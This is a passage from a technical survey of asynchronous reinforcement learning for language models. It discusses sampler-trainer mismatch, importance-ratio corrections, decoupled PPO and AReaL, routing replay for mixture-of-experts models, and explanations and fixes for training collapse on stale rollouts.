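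The ratio for such a token is at most about 0.025, so exact weighting nearly removes it from the gradient. The tokens after it are more harmful because they continue from a prefix that is very unlikely under the trainer's probabilities, yet their own ratios are close to 1, so they keep almost their full weight. Averaging the ratios over the response also hides the problem. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest have ratios of 1, the geometric mean is 0.996.

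Capping the importance ratios delayed the resulting explosion in entropy by only a few training steps. Meituan's developers therefore discard a whole response if any token's probability differs between the sampler and the trainer by more than a set amount. They also discard responses whose entropy is far above the batch average.

Mixture-of-experts models amplify small differences between engines. If the router that chooses a token's experts scores two of them almost equally, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and that change affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues compared the logits from the two engines and found that the differences stayed close to zero in a dense model, which has no experts to choose from, while some were very large in a mixture-of-experts model. Large differences became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

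Yu and colleagues also explain why uncertain tokens have the most extreme ratios. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$, and the trainer's odds for it are $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the inference engine's, then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When the odds differ by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, the probability ratio is 1.02 for a token with $p = 0.99$ and 2.8 for one with $p = 0.1$. In a trained mixture of experts, $(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 0.16 but its square averaged 22.9, so a few tokens supply most of the noise in an exactly weighted gradient. One correction caps $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead of the ratio, which keeps the bias from falling mainly on uncertain tokens. It had the best average accuracy of the corrections compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

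### Training with no mismatch

The zero-mismatch diagnosis uses a purpose-built inference engine, VeXact, to measure how much harm mismatch does by itself. VeXact runs the same model code and kernels as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which leaves no policy lag. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same recipe remained stable and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Since only the engine differed, engine mismatch alone was enough to ruin the vLLM run. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model was also much more stable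 with VeXact.

They then trained the smaller model using GRPO with four updates per batch. With vLLM there are two possible denominators for the ratio, the trainer's recomputed $\pi_{\text{old}}$ or the engine's own $\mu$:

| Engine and denominator | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where the two are equal | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then falls to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
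| vLLM, $\mu$ | Falls to about 0.4 |

Using $\mu$ includes the mismatch factor that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ leaves out, but the run still failed. The researchers attribute this to the optimiser improving the trainer's probabilities in ways that don't always carry over to the inference engine. To test this, they recomputed log-probabilities after the updates in the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics. With vLLM, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens had moved against the sign of their advantage, while with VeXact none had.

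In the run that used $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates of the KL divergence stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so they were not useful as an early warning.

Training with vLLM did closely follow the VeXact run when the researchers capped $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ for each token and also rejected responses with a large accumulated mismatch. Rejecting responses by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ gave higher rewards than rejecting them by the total ratio $\pi/\mu$. This is good evidence for treating the two factors separately, though it comes from one small model trained on mathematics.

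### Removing the mismatch at its source

Kernels that give bitwise-identical results remove the mismatch completely, but they are slower because they can't choose the fastest way to divide each batch. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average slowdown at a factor of two. Faster versions are appearing, and VeXact credits DeepSeek-V4 with several of the improvements.

Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of numbers but stores each one coarsely. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but has eight times finer spacing and a narrower range. The VeXact study cites two groups that found training more stable with FP16. However, Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when they kept the main copy of the weights in FP16.

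Gu and colleagues studied a much larger mismatch. Generating rollouts with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits is faster, but the trainer normally computes with 16. Their method, QaRL, runs the trainer's forward pass in the same low precision as the rollouts and keeps the backward pass in full precision. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, low-precision rollouts alone gave an average mathematics score of 45.7. QaRL raised it to 51.2, close to the 52.1 of full BF16 training, and was 1.3 times as fast. They also proposed a stricter clipping rule, which may account for some of the gain.

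For mixtures of experts, the trainer can reuse earlier routing decisions instead of making its own. There are two versions of this *routing replay*:

- R2 records the experts that the trainer selects with the old weights and reuses them during the updates. This prevents routing changes from making the lag factor jump, and it is the version that GRPO needed in the GSPO experiments.
- R3 records the experts that the inference engine selected, so it also removes routing differences between the engines. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which introduced it, takes only the choice of experts from the engine. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn.

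DeepSeek uses the same idea as R3 under the name Keep Routing.

According to RadixArk, R3 stores one 32-bit integer per token for every selected expert in every layer. In a model that selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, a 10,000-token response needs about 15 megabytes, nearly 400 times as much as its log-probabilities. RadixArk also warns that R3 may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, where the ratios differ from 1 for many other reasons.

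Old routes can also become outdated as the weights change. *PR2* (2026) argues that replay may keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would select, and proposes predicting the new routes instead. *Router Drift Control* (2026) lets the trainer choose its own routes and drops responses whose routing has drifted too far.

### Decoupled PPO

None of these fixes deals with lag itself. PPO uses the old policy for two purposes, and Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, showed how to separate them. Taking the old policy's probability out of the ratio turns PPO's objective for one token into

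$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\Big(\pi\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\pi,\,(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}},\,(1+\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\,\hat A\Big)$$

The $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in front corrects for the source of the data, so it must be the behaviour policy $\mu$. The other two set the band that limits the step. Any recent policy can do that, and the one chosen is the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Substituting both gives the decoupled objective:

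$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\min\Big(r\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\Big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

When clipping is inactive, the weight on the gradient is $\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}} = \frac{\pi}{\mu}$. The proximal policy cancels, so it only affects when clipping sets the gradient to zero.

In the two-answer example, where $\pi(A)$ has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, ordinary PPO gets no gradient because it uses $\mu$ as both the behavior policy and the proximal policy. If the proximal policy is instead the current policy at the start of the step, $r$ is 1 for both answers and the first update has the correct gradient of 0.16. Clipping then removes B's gradient once $\pi(A)$ exceeds 0.84 and A's once it exceeds 0.96.

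Using the recent policy in both places would also start the ratios at 1, but it would weight the old data as if it were fresh. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient would be 0.25 instead of 0.16. Using the same old policy in both places therefore either blocks learning or biases it.

Hilton and colleagues tested all three choices on Procgen, a set of 16 video game environments. They held each batch of data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before training on it, with 65,536 game steps per iteration, and averaged four runs:

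- With the recent policy in both places, training became very unstable after even a little staleness.
- With the behaviour policy in both places, a little staleness slowed learning unnecessarily, although the tighter limit helped when the data was very old.
- With the decoupled objective, performance fell only slightly up to a staleness of about 8 iterations, or more than 500,000 game steps.

An iteration in these games isn't equivalent to an update of a language model, so the 8 doesn't transfer directly.

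### AReaL

*AReaL*, a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, applies the decoupled objective to reasoning models. Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of the weights as the proximal policy, but AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step so that it doesn't have to maintain an average. When a batch arrives, the trainer computes its token probabilities once with those weights and then makes several mini-batch updates.

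The system limits lag by controlling when the engine may start a new response. If $N_r$ is the number of responses started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size and $i$ is the current version, it requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the maximum lag in training steps. With $B = 100$, $i = 10$ and $\eta = 4$, the engine may start responses up to number 1,500. That response belongs to the batch that the trainer will use at version 14, so its lag will be 4 if the trainer takes responses in order. A small $\eta$ can make the engine wait when a few responses are very long.

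To test the objective, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 250 steps with different limits:

| Maximum lag in steps | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary PPO | MATH-500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
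| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

Without lag, the model scored 42.0% and 89.2%. The decoupled objective stayed within a point of both scores up to a lag of 8, while ordinary PPO lost over 6 points on AIME at that lag. Ordinary PPO did much worse at a lag of 4 than at 8, which lag alone can't explain. Each result comes from a single run, so the run at a lag of 4 may have been unlucky.

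The headline speedup of 2.77 compares AReaL with its own synchronous version. veRL, a separate synchronous library, was faster than that version in all four tests, so it is the better baseline:

| Model and task | veRL | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL | Speedup over veRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 33.6 h | 41.0 h | 14.8 h | 2.3 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 52.1 h | 57.7 h | 25.4 h | 2.1 |
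| 14 billion, coding | 44.4 h | 48.8 h | 21.9 h | 2.0 |
| 32 billion, coding | 46.4 h | 51.1 h | 31.1 h | 1.5 |

Final accuracy was about the same as in AReaL's synchronous runs, or slightly better.

### When the old log-probabilities no longer exist

AReaL separates correcting the data from limiting the step, but it doesn't separate lag from engine mismatch. That takes three factors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}}_{\text{change within this step}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{earlier lag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}$$

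In synchronous training, the trainer can compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$ before its first update on a batch, so the middle factor is 1. In asynchronous training, the trainer has often discarded the old weights by the time a response arrives. The inference engine can save $\mu$, but only the training software can compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Without $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the last two factors can't be separated, and AReaL's weight $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ combines them. A tight mask meant for engine errors then also drops tokens whose probability has changed through learning.

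Guan and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the exact values:

- The trainer keeps copies of old weights and reloads them. In their tests, this added 25 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model and 150 for a 30-billion-parameter one, and took 40 and 76 gigabytes of ordinary memory.
- A separate copy of the model computes the old log-probabilities while the main one trains. With one division of the GPUs, this cut the time from 305 to 284 seconds, but with another it raised it from 237 to 254.
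- The system stops generation before every update, computes the log-probabilities of all unfinished responses with the weights it still holds, and then resumes. This needs no old copies, but generation has to pause each time.

Their alternative, which uses fewer resources, replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with Hilton and colleagues' moving average. They choose the decay rate so that the average lies near the middle of the range of versions in use. For a maximum lag of 3, the rate is 0.6 and the average age is 1.5 updates. The system resets the average to the current weights if the masks leave fewer than 90% of tokens active, which indicates that the average has fallen too far behind. The method added 8 seconds for the smaller model and 34 for the larger.

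Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid the extra computation entirely. They estimate the proximal policy from two log-probabilities that the trainer already has:

$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}} = \alpha\log\mu + (1-\alpha)\log\pi, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{d}$$

where $d$ is the token's lag, and $\alpha$ is 1 if the lag is 0. This replaces a calculation of about 4 to 8 seconds per step with one of about a millisecond. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 14.5 hours, compared with 16.1 when the trainer computed the proximal policy and 26.2 for synchronous training. The final rewards of the two asynchronous runs were nearly equal, at 0.623 and 0.627. The advertised speedup of 1.8 is relative to synchronous training, and most of it comes from asynchrony. The synchronous run ended at only 0.443, which is surprising for training on fresh data and suggests a problem with that baseline.

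Guan and colleagues prove that this kind of interpolation doesn't recover the missing information. Substituting the formula gives $\pi/\pi_{\text{prox}} = (\pi/\mu)^{\alpha}$, so clipping this ratio is the same as clipping the total ratio $\pi/\mu$ with a different band. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the band for $\pi/\mu$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 at a lag of 1, from 0.41 to 2.07 at a lag of 4, and from 0.17 to 4.3 at a lag of 8. A-3PO therefore uses one total ratio with a limit that loosens as rollouts age, which may be a sensible rule in its own right.

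### One total ratio or two factors

Guan and colleagues compared these approaches on agent tasks with a maximum lag of three versions. The table averages the success rates on five sets of tasks, including retail and airline customer service:

| Proximal policy | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent version available | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Linear interpolation | 39.5% | 43.1% |
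| Moving average with resets | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| Exact, from saved weights | 44.2% | 47.8% |

By their own proof, interpolation is equivalent to using one total ratio, so exact separation scored almost 5 points higher than a single total ratio on both models. The gain over the first row is harder to interpret because the researchers avoided making several updates on one batch where possible. If the proximal policy was the version just before a single update, $\pi/\pi_{\text{prox}}$ was always 1 and PPO's clipping never acted. The other methods may then have gained partly from having a working limit on lag. Exact separation also clips around $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which recreates the problem that Hilton and colleagues solved, although this matters little at a lag of 3.

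A system that saved $\mu$ can always compute the correct total ratio without $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Splitting that ratio into two factors only helps in choosing limits. For a dense model with matching precision, mismatch is usually small compared with lag, and one ratio is probably enough. The case for two factors is stronger for mixture-of-experts models and low-precision rollouts.

In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the total ratio $\pi/\mu$ and mask tokens for which it falls outside a band. They focus on the advantage, arguing that no weight on a token can correct an advantage that depends on how the old policy finished the response.

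COPC estimates advantages with a value network, as PPO does. Let $\delta_j$ be the temporal-difference error at token $j$, which is the reward there plus the change in predicted future reward. The advantage at token $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the influence of distant tokens and $\bar\rho_j$ is the token's total ratio, clipped to a band around 1. With every $\bar\rho_j$ equal to 1, the estimate describes the old policy. With unclipped ratios, it describes the current policy but is noisier. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2 in the two-answer example, it describes a policy that chooses A with probability 0.6, between the old policy's 0.5 and the current policy's 0.8.

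COPC beat the strongest other asynchronous method by 2.0 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 on search tasks, where most of the others collapsed late in training. Removing the correction to the advantage lowered its scores on both. Its steps were 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's, and its gains persisted at a lag of 64. At lags of 8, 12 and 16, a tight mask worked best with a loose correction to the advantage, and a loose mask with a tight correction, so developers have to tune the two together.

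## When training on stale data collapses

Biased and noisy gradients often only slow training. In some runs, though, reward rises for dozens or hundreds of updates and then falls steeply within a few. This is *collapse*, which *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* defines as an abrupt, severe fall in the average reward of the training rollouts, with validation accuracy as supporting evidence. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, also require that the run never recovers. By their definition, some of the collapses below are only severe dips, because new rollouts allowed the run to recover.

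### What collapse is not

Stale data can lower accuracy or slow training without causing collapse. *RLAX* (2025) describes runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in which high staleness slowed convergence and delayed the plateau. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model received 32 updates on each batch of rollouts. Ignoring the staleness lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and using unclipped token-level importance ratios lowered it by 4.6 to 6.3 points. Clipped ratios caused no measurable loss.

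Entropy often explodes when a policy collapses, but the two are distinct. Truncated sampling can raise entropy even on fresh data, and a collapsing policy can become almost deterministic. In Pan (2026), *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, entropy fell to 0.03–0.05 nats in some collapsing runs and rose to 3–7 nats in others.

The training reward falls in a collapse, whereas it keeps rising in overoptimization. The collapse experiments below all use a program to check answers, which makes overoptimization much less likely.

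### Interval times learning rate

The most systematic study of collapse is *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. Its main experiments trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition math problems. The trainer made one update on each batch of 2,048 responses and sent new weights to the inference engine every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The experiments tested each interval with four constant learning rates. The runs used ordinary GRPO with its clipped ratio and a small KL penalty, with no other protection against stale data.

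The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models:

| Updates between deliveries of weights | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In the middle row, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the second set of delivered weights was the first to produce bad rollouts, so the run collapsed after 2 × 16 = 32 updates. The learning rates of those updates add up to 32 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The sum was the same at half that learning rate, where the run collapsed after 64 updates, and at 2 × 10⁻⁷, where it collapsed after 160. At 10⁻⁷, the sum reaches 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ after 320 updates, but the run passed that point without collapsing.

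Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval should therefore halve the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the timing of the collapse depended only on the cumulative learning rate.

Longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model located the boundary more precisely. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ (a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶), the model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. At the same interval, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ had only postponed collapse from update 32 to update 320, and the cumulative learning rate at collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases. The stable run passed that total at update 400.

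Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of problems with an interval of 16, collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates. Each collapse came at a cumulative learning rate of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the Llama value. At 10⁻⁷, the model was still stable after about 800 updates. All the Qwen runs used the same interval, so they support the link between collapse and learning rate but can't show whether that link is independent of the interval.

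### How precise the collapse clock is

The sums agree exactly because the measurement is coarse. The researchers date a collapse to the first delivered weights that produce bad rollouts, so the trainer's model may have failed at any time since the previous delivery. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates. A true limit of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ would produce the same table once each collapse was rounded up to the next delivery. The researchers calculate that the limit is between 2.88 and 3.20 × 10⁻⁵.

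The column for 2 × 10⁻⁷ is the best test of whether the interval affects when the failure happens. The failure came between updates 144 and 160 with an interval of 16, and between updates 128 and 160 with an interval of 32, so any effect of the interval must have been small in these runs.

When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, longer lags made training collapse noticeably sooner. Runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed around updates 220, 150 and 130, respectively. If the timing depended only on the learning rate, all three would have collapsed at the same time.

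### The bias bound and the feedback model

The study explains both rules with a theory in two parts, a proved bound and a model with more assumptions. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the average gradient on stale rollouts and the average gradient on fresh ones, at the same weights. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a lag of $k_t$ updates,

$$\|\delta_t\| \le C\,U\,k_t\,\eta$$

where $U$ limits the size of an optimiser update before the learning rate scales it. The constant $C$ covers two effects of moving the weights: the old responses become less typical of the current policy, and their ratios change. The lag climbs from 0 to $S-1$ between deliveries and then returns to 0, so the bound has a sawtooth shape. Its average is proportional to $(S-1)\eta/2$, or roughly to the interval $S$ times the learning rate.

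The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, and a bias that kept changing direction would mostly cancel out. The feedback model therefore assumes that the bias pushes the weights further the way they have just been moving. Let $s_n$ measure how consistently the updates in interval $n$ point the same way, from 0 to 1. Apart from a fading push from the task itself,

$$s_{n+1} = \Phi(\gamma s_n), \qquad \gamma \propto \frac{(S-1)\,\eta}{2\sigma}$$

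where $\sigma$ is the noise in the gradient. The function $\Phi$ increases but stays below 1, because the Adam optimiser rescales its steps to a roughly constant size.

One simple choice is $\Phi(r) = r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which puts the threshold at $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a consistency of 0.5 falls to 0.37, then to 0.28, and eventually to zero. With $\gamma = 2$, the consistency settles at 0.87, and the weights keep drifting in one direction. If training collapses once the weights are a distance $R$ from their starting point, and they move a distance $v$ per unit of cumulative learning rate, it will do so at a cumulative learning rate of $R/v$.

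This simple $\Phi$ doesn't fit the data well. A run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ is at most 25% above the boundary, so its consistency would be at most 0.6, while a run at 8 × 10⁻⁶ would have a consistency of at least 0.92. The run closer to the boundary should then need at least 1.5 times the other's cumulative learning rate to collapse, but the recorded times allow a factor of at most 1.33. The researchers show that another $\Phi$ could jump to fast drift at the threshold, but they have not measured the real one.

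The study lists the checks that its model still needs:

- Comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same weights would show whether the bias really reinforces recent movement.
- Tracking the optimiser's updates would show whether they keep their direction and speed after new weights arrive.
- Measuring how far the weights have moved would show whether reward fails at a fixed distance.

The direction of the bias is the most doubtful assumption. In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reinforces the policy's recent movement on prompts that the model solves less than half the time, and opposes it on prompts that the model solves more often. With two or three responses per group, this effect disappears, and clipping tends to oppose further movement. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in a real run.

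Most settings had a single seed, except for the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32, where three seeds collapsed at the same delivery for every learning rate. The numerical limits also don't transfer to other set-ups. In *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026), GRPO without a working importance ratio was still stable after 100 updates at a product of 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. That experiment used a different batch size (128 responses), model and set of problems.

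### A few heavy weights

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse of their runs to variance, because the effective sample size fell first. They argue that once a few responses dominate an update, the policy moves abruptly away from the sampler. This would make the next importance ratios even more unequal.

Training can also collapse without large importance weights. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on school mathematics and sent new parameters to the sampler every 96 updates. The code took the ratio's denominator from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's and made only one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and nothing was clipped. Accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% with all three data orders. When the same set-up used token ratios with the sampler's recorded probabilities as the denominator,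 capped at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

The Llama study's formulas use the sampler's probabilities. If its code used recomputed probabilities instead, as Pan's did, its scaling laws describe training with no correction for staleness.

A faulty experiment can also produce what looks like a collapse from stale data. In a smaller system, Pan's replay queue reused its first 48 responses for 33 updates before moving on to new ones. With capped ratios, the reward fell to zero well after the repeats had ended. When each update used a new batch, the same method reached 67% to 68% accuracy.

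### Consecutive gradients that align

Xu and colleagues instead compare the directions of consecutive updates, using the cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In synchronous training, the similarity stayed close to zero. With stale rollouts, it became large and erratic, and at a lag of 16 it began to rise around update 80, before the collapse at update 150. They argue that stale rollouts keep reinforcing the previous direction, so the policy overshoots.

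Their method, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), acts on the similarity $c$:

- If $|c|$ is at most 0.05, the update goes ahead unchanged.
- If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC multiplies the part of the gradient along the previous one by $0.05/|c|$.
- If it is 0.3 or more, GAC skips the update.

At a similarity of 0.2, for example, GAC keeps a quarter of the part along the previous gradient. That shortens the whole gradient by only about 2%. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks, with a lag of 16 in the last three columns:

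| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO | M2PO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

GAC almost closed the gap to synchronous training, which is decent evidence that repeated movement in one direction is harmful. But GAC also skips some updates entirely, so part of the benefit may come from training less on the worst batches.

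The accompanying theorem offers less support. It assumes that the bias keeps reinforcing the previous gradient, which is the point in dispute. The resulting bound improves when the bias aligns with the true gradient and worsens only when the bias grows.

### Limits that are too wide for some tokens

Yang and colleagues start from the fact that PPO gives every token the same clipping band. In asynchronous training, most tokens have ratios close to 1, but a few have drifted much further, and those few can still move outwards until they reach the edge of the band. The proposed remedy, the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), narrows the band for the 10% of tokens in each batch with the largest absolute log-ratio $|d|$. If $q$ is the value that separates this 10% from the rest, SAT multiplies the width of the band on the side where the ratio lies by

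$$\frac{1}{1+(d/q)^2}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.15. Its log-ratio is 0.14, so the upper edge of its band drops from 1.2 to about 1.02, and the token loses its gradient. SAT uses the ratio rather than the token's age, so it can also restrict a fresh token with a large engine mismatch.

SAT was tested on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture of experts, with the sampler receiving new weights every 8 updates. Plain GRPO and GSPO collapsed around steps 429 and 424, while the versions with SAT did not. Capping the ratios also prevented collapse, as did replaying the sampler's choice of experts. The tests therefore show that narrower limits help, but not that wide limits caused the collapse.

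*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traces a training collapse to some tokens in failed responses that had already become extremely unlikely, with importance ratios below 10⁻⁴. In the experiment, the model was updated 1,024 times on each round of rollouts. Clipping the ratio to PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept training stable, but performance plateaued at a low level. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

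Masking only those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens after them did. The later tokens kept their weight even though they followed a very unlikely prefix, as with the engine errors in *LongCat-Next*. Narrowing the band for tokens with extreme ratios wouldn't affect these later tokens.

### Sampling temperature

In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan changed how the data was sampled instead of changing the update. The experiments used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems, with token ratios capped at 2. When the sampler received new weights every 192 updates, all three runs climbed to about 80% and then fell to between 32% and 53% at update 190, just before the first new weights arrived. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8, while the trainer kept computing the current policy at 1, prevented this drop.

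The table gives the average accuracy near the end of 300 updates, for two data orders:

| Sampling temperature | Updates between deliveries | Learning rate | Runs that degraded severely | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 of 2 | 60.5% |
| 0.8 | 192 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 2 | 78.9% |

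Lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, as expected from the Llama study, but the model learned less in the same number of updates.

According to Pan, sampling at a lower temperature picks fewer improbable tokens, whose importance ratios drift fastest. After 110 updates, the KL divergence between trainer and sampler was 0.05 to 0.06 nats with the lower temperature and 0.12 to 0.13 without it.

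Pan then used this to make a prediction. With an interval of 192, a 7-billion-parameter model degraded around update 120 without cooling and around update 180 with it. With an interval of 144, uncooled models should therefore degrade before the first delivery, and cooled ones should reach it intact. This happened in all four runs, two of each kind. The cooled runs ended at 92% and 93%, and the uncooled ones at 68% and 81%, although one cooled run dipped temporarily in its second interval.

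With an interval of 288, lowering the sampling temperature only delayed collapse, and a temperature of 0.6 was no better than 0.8. Without importance ratios, lower-temperature runs still collapsed at an interval of 96. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw collapse despite sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same run. For instance, cooling makes extreme ratios rarer, which would help whether those ratios do harm by adding noise or because the limits are too wide.

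Changing the batch size would help show whether noise or feedback causes collapse. Quadrupling the batch roughly halves the noise in the gradient. If collapse comes from the noise that a few large importance weights add, runs should then survive longer. In the feedback model, noise is in the denominator of $\gamma$, so halving it doubles $\gamma$ and makes collapse more likely at the same learning rate.

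Comparing stale and fresh gradients shortly before a collapse would also help. A difference due only to noise should shrink towards zero when averaged over many batches. If Xu and colleagues are right, a difference along the recent direction of training should remain.

The proposed fixes need better controls too. A control for GAC would skip the same number of updates at random. A control for SAT would narrow the band for randomly chosen tokens instead of those with the largest ratios. To test whether temperature matters apart from the divergence it prevents, one could update an uncooled sampler's weights often enough that its KL divergence matches that of a cooled sampler.

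### Why a healthy-looking run may still collapse

Rising reward is weak evidence of stability because unstable runs can also improve for a long time. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the Llama models learned for about 300 updates before collapsing. *VESPO* (2026) reports that the GSPO run with the lowest staleness of the five tested collapsed around step 1,200.

Training reward also lags behind the current model because it is measured on rollouts from the sampler's old weights. It can't show damage to the current model until the sampler receives that model's weights. In Pan's runs with an interval of 192, the starting model generated every training response for the first 192 updates, so only validation with the current weights revealed the fall at update 190.

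A run with low gradient alignment can still collapse. In the Llama run that collapsed at update 320, gradient similarity settled at about 0.05 after early learning and rose again only shortly before the reward fell. GAC would not change an update at that level of similarity.

The cosine similarity can be low even when the parameters drift steadily, because it gives most weight to the parameters with the noisiest gradients, whereas Adam rescales each parameter separately. In an example from the Llama study, one group of parameters accounts for a millionth of the total variance of the gradient noise, and its signal is ten times its own noise. If the other parameters have no signal, the similarity is only about 0.0001, yet Adam moves that group in the same direction at almost full speed. High similarity is ambiguous too, because it can also occur briefly in stable runs while their reward is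 first rising.

In Pan's experiments, the KL divergence between trainer and sampler did not reliably predict collapse. In the uncooled runs with capped ratios, it rose above one nat between 9 and 42 updates before the collapse. In some cooled runs it did so only afterward, and one run collapsed without the divergence ever reaching one nat.

Even validation with the current weights can be misleading if it always picks the most probable token. In one uncooled 7-billion-parameter run, validation accuracy fell at update 130 but recovered ten updates later. After the sampler received the new weights at update 144, most of its responses ran to the length limit without earning a reward.

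## Learning from old rollouts without importance ratios

The usual argument for importance ratios is that good learning needs an unbiased gradient for the current policy, and that getting one from old responses requires the ratio.

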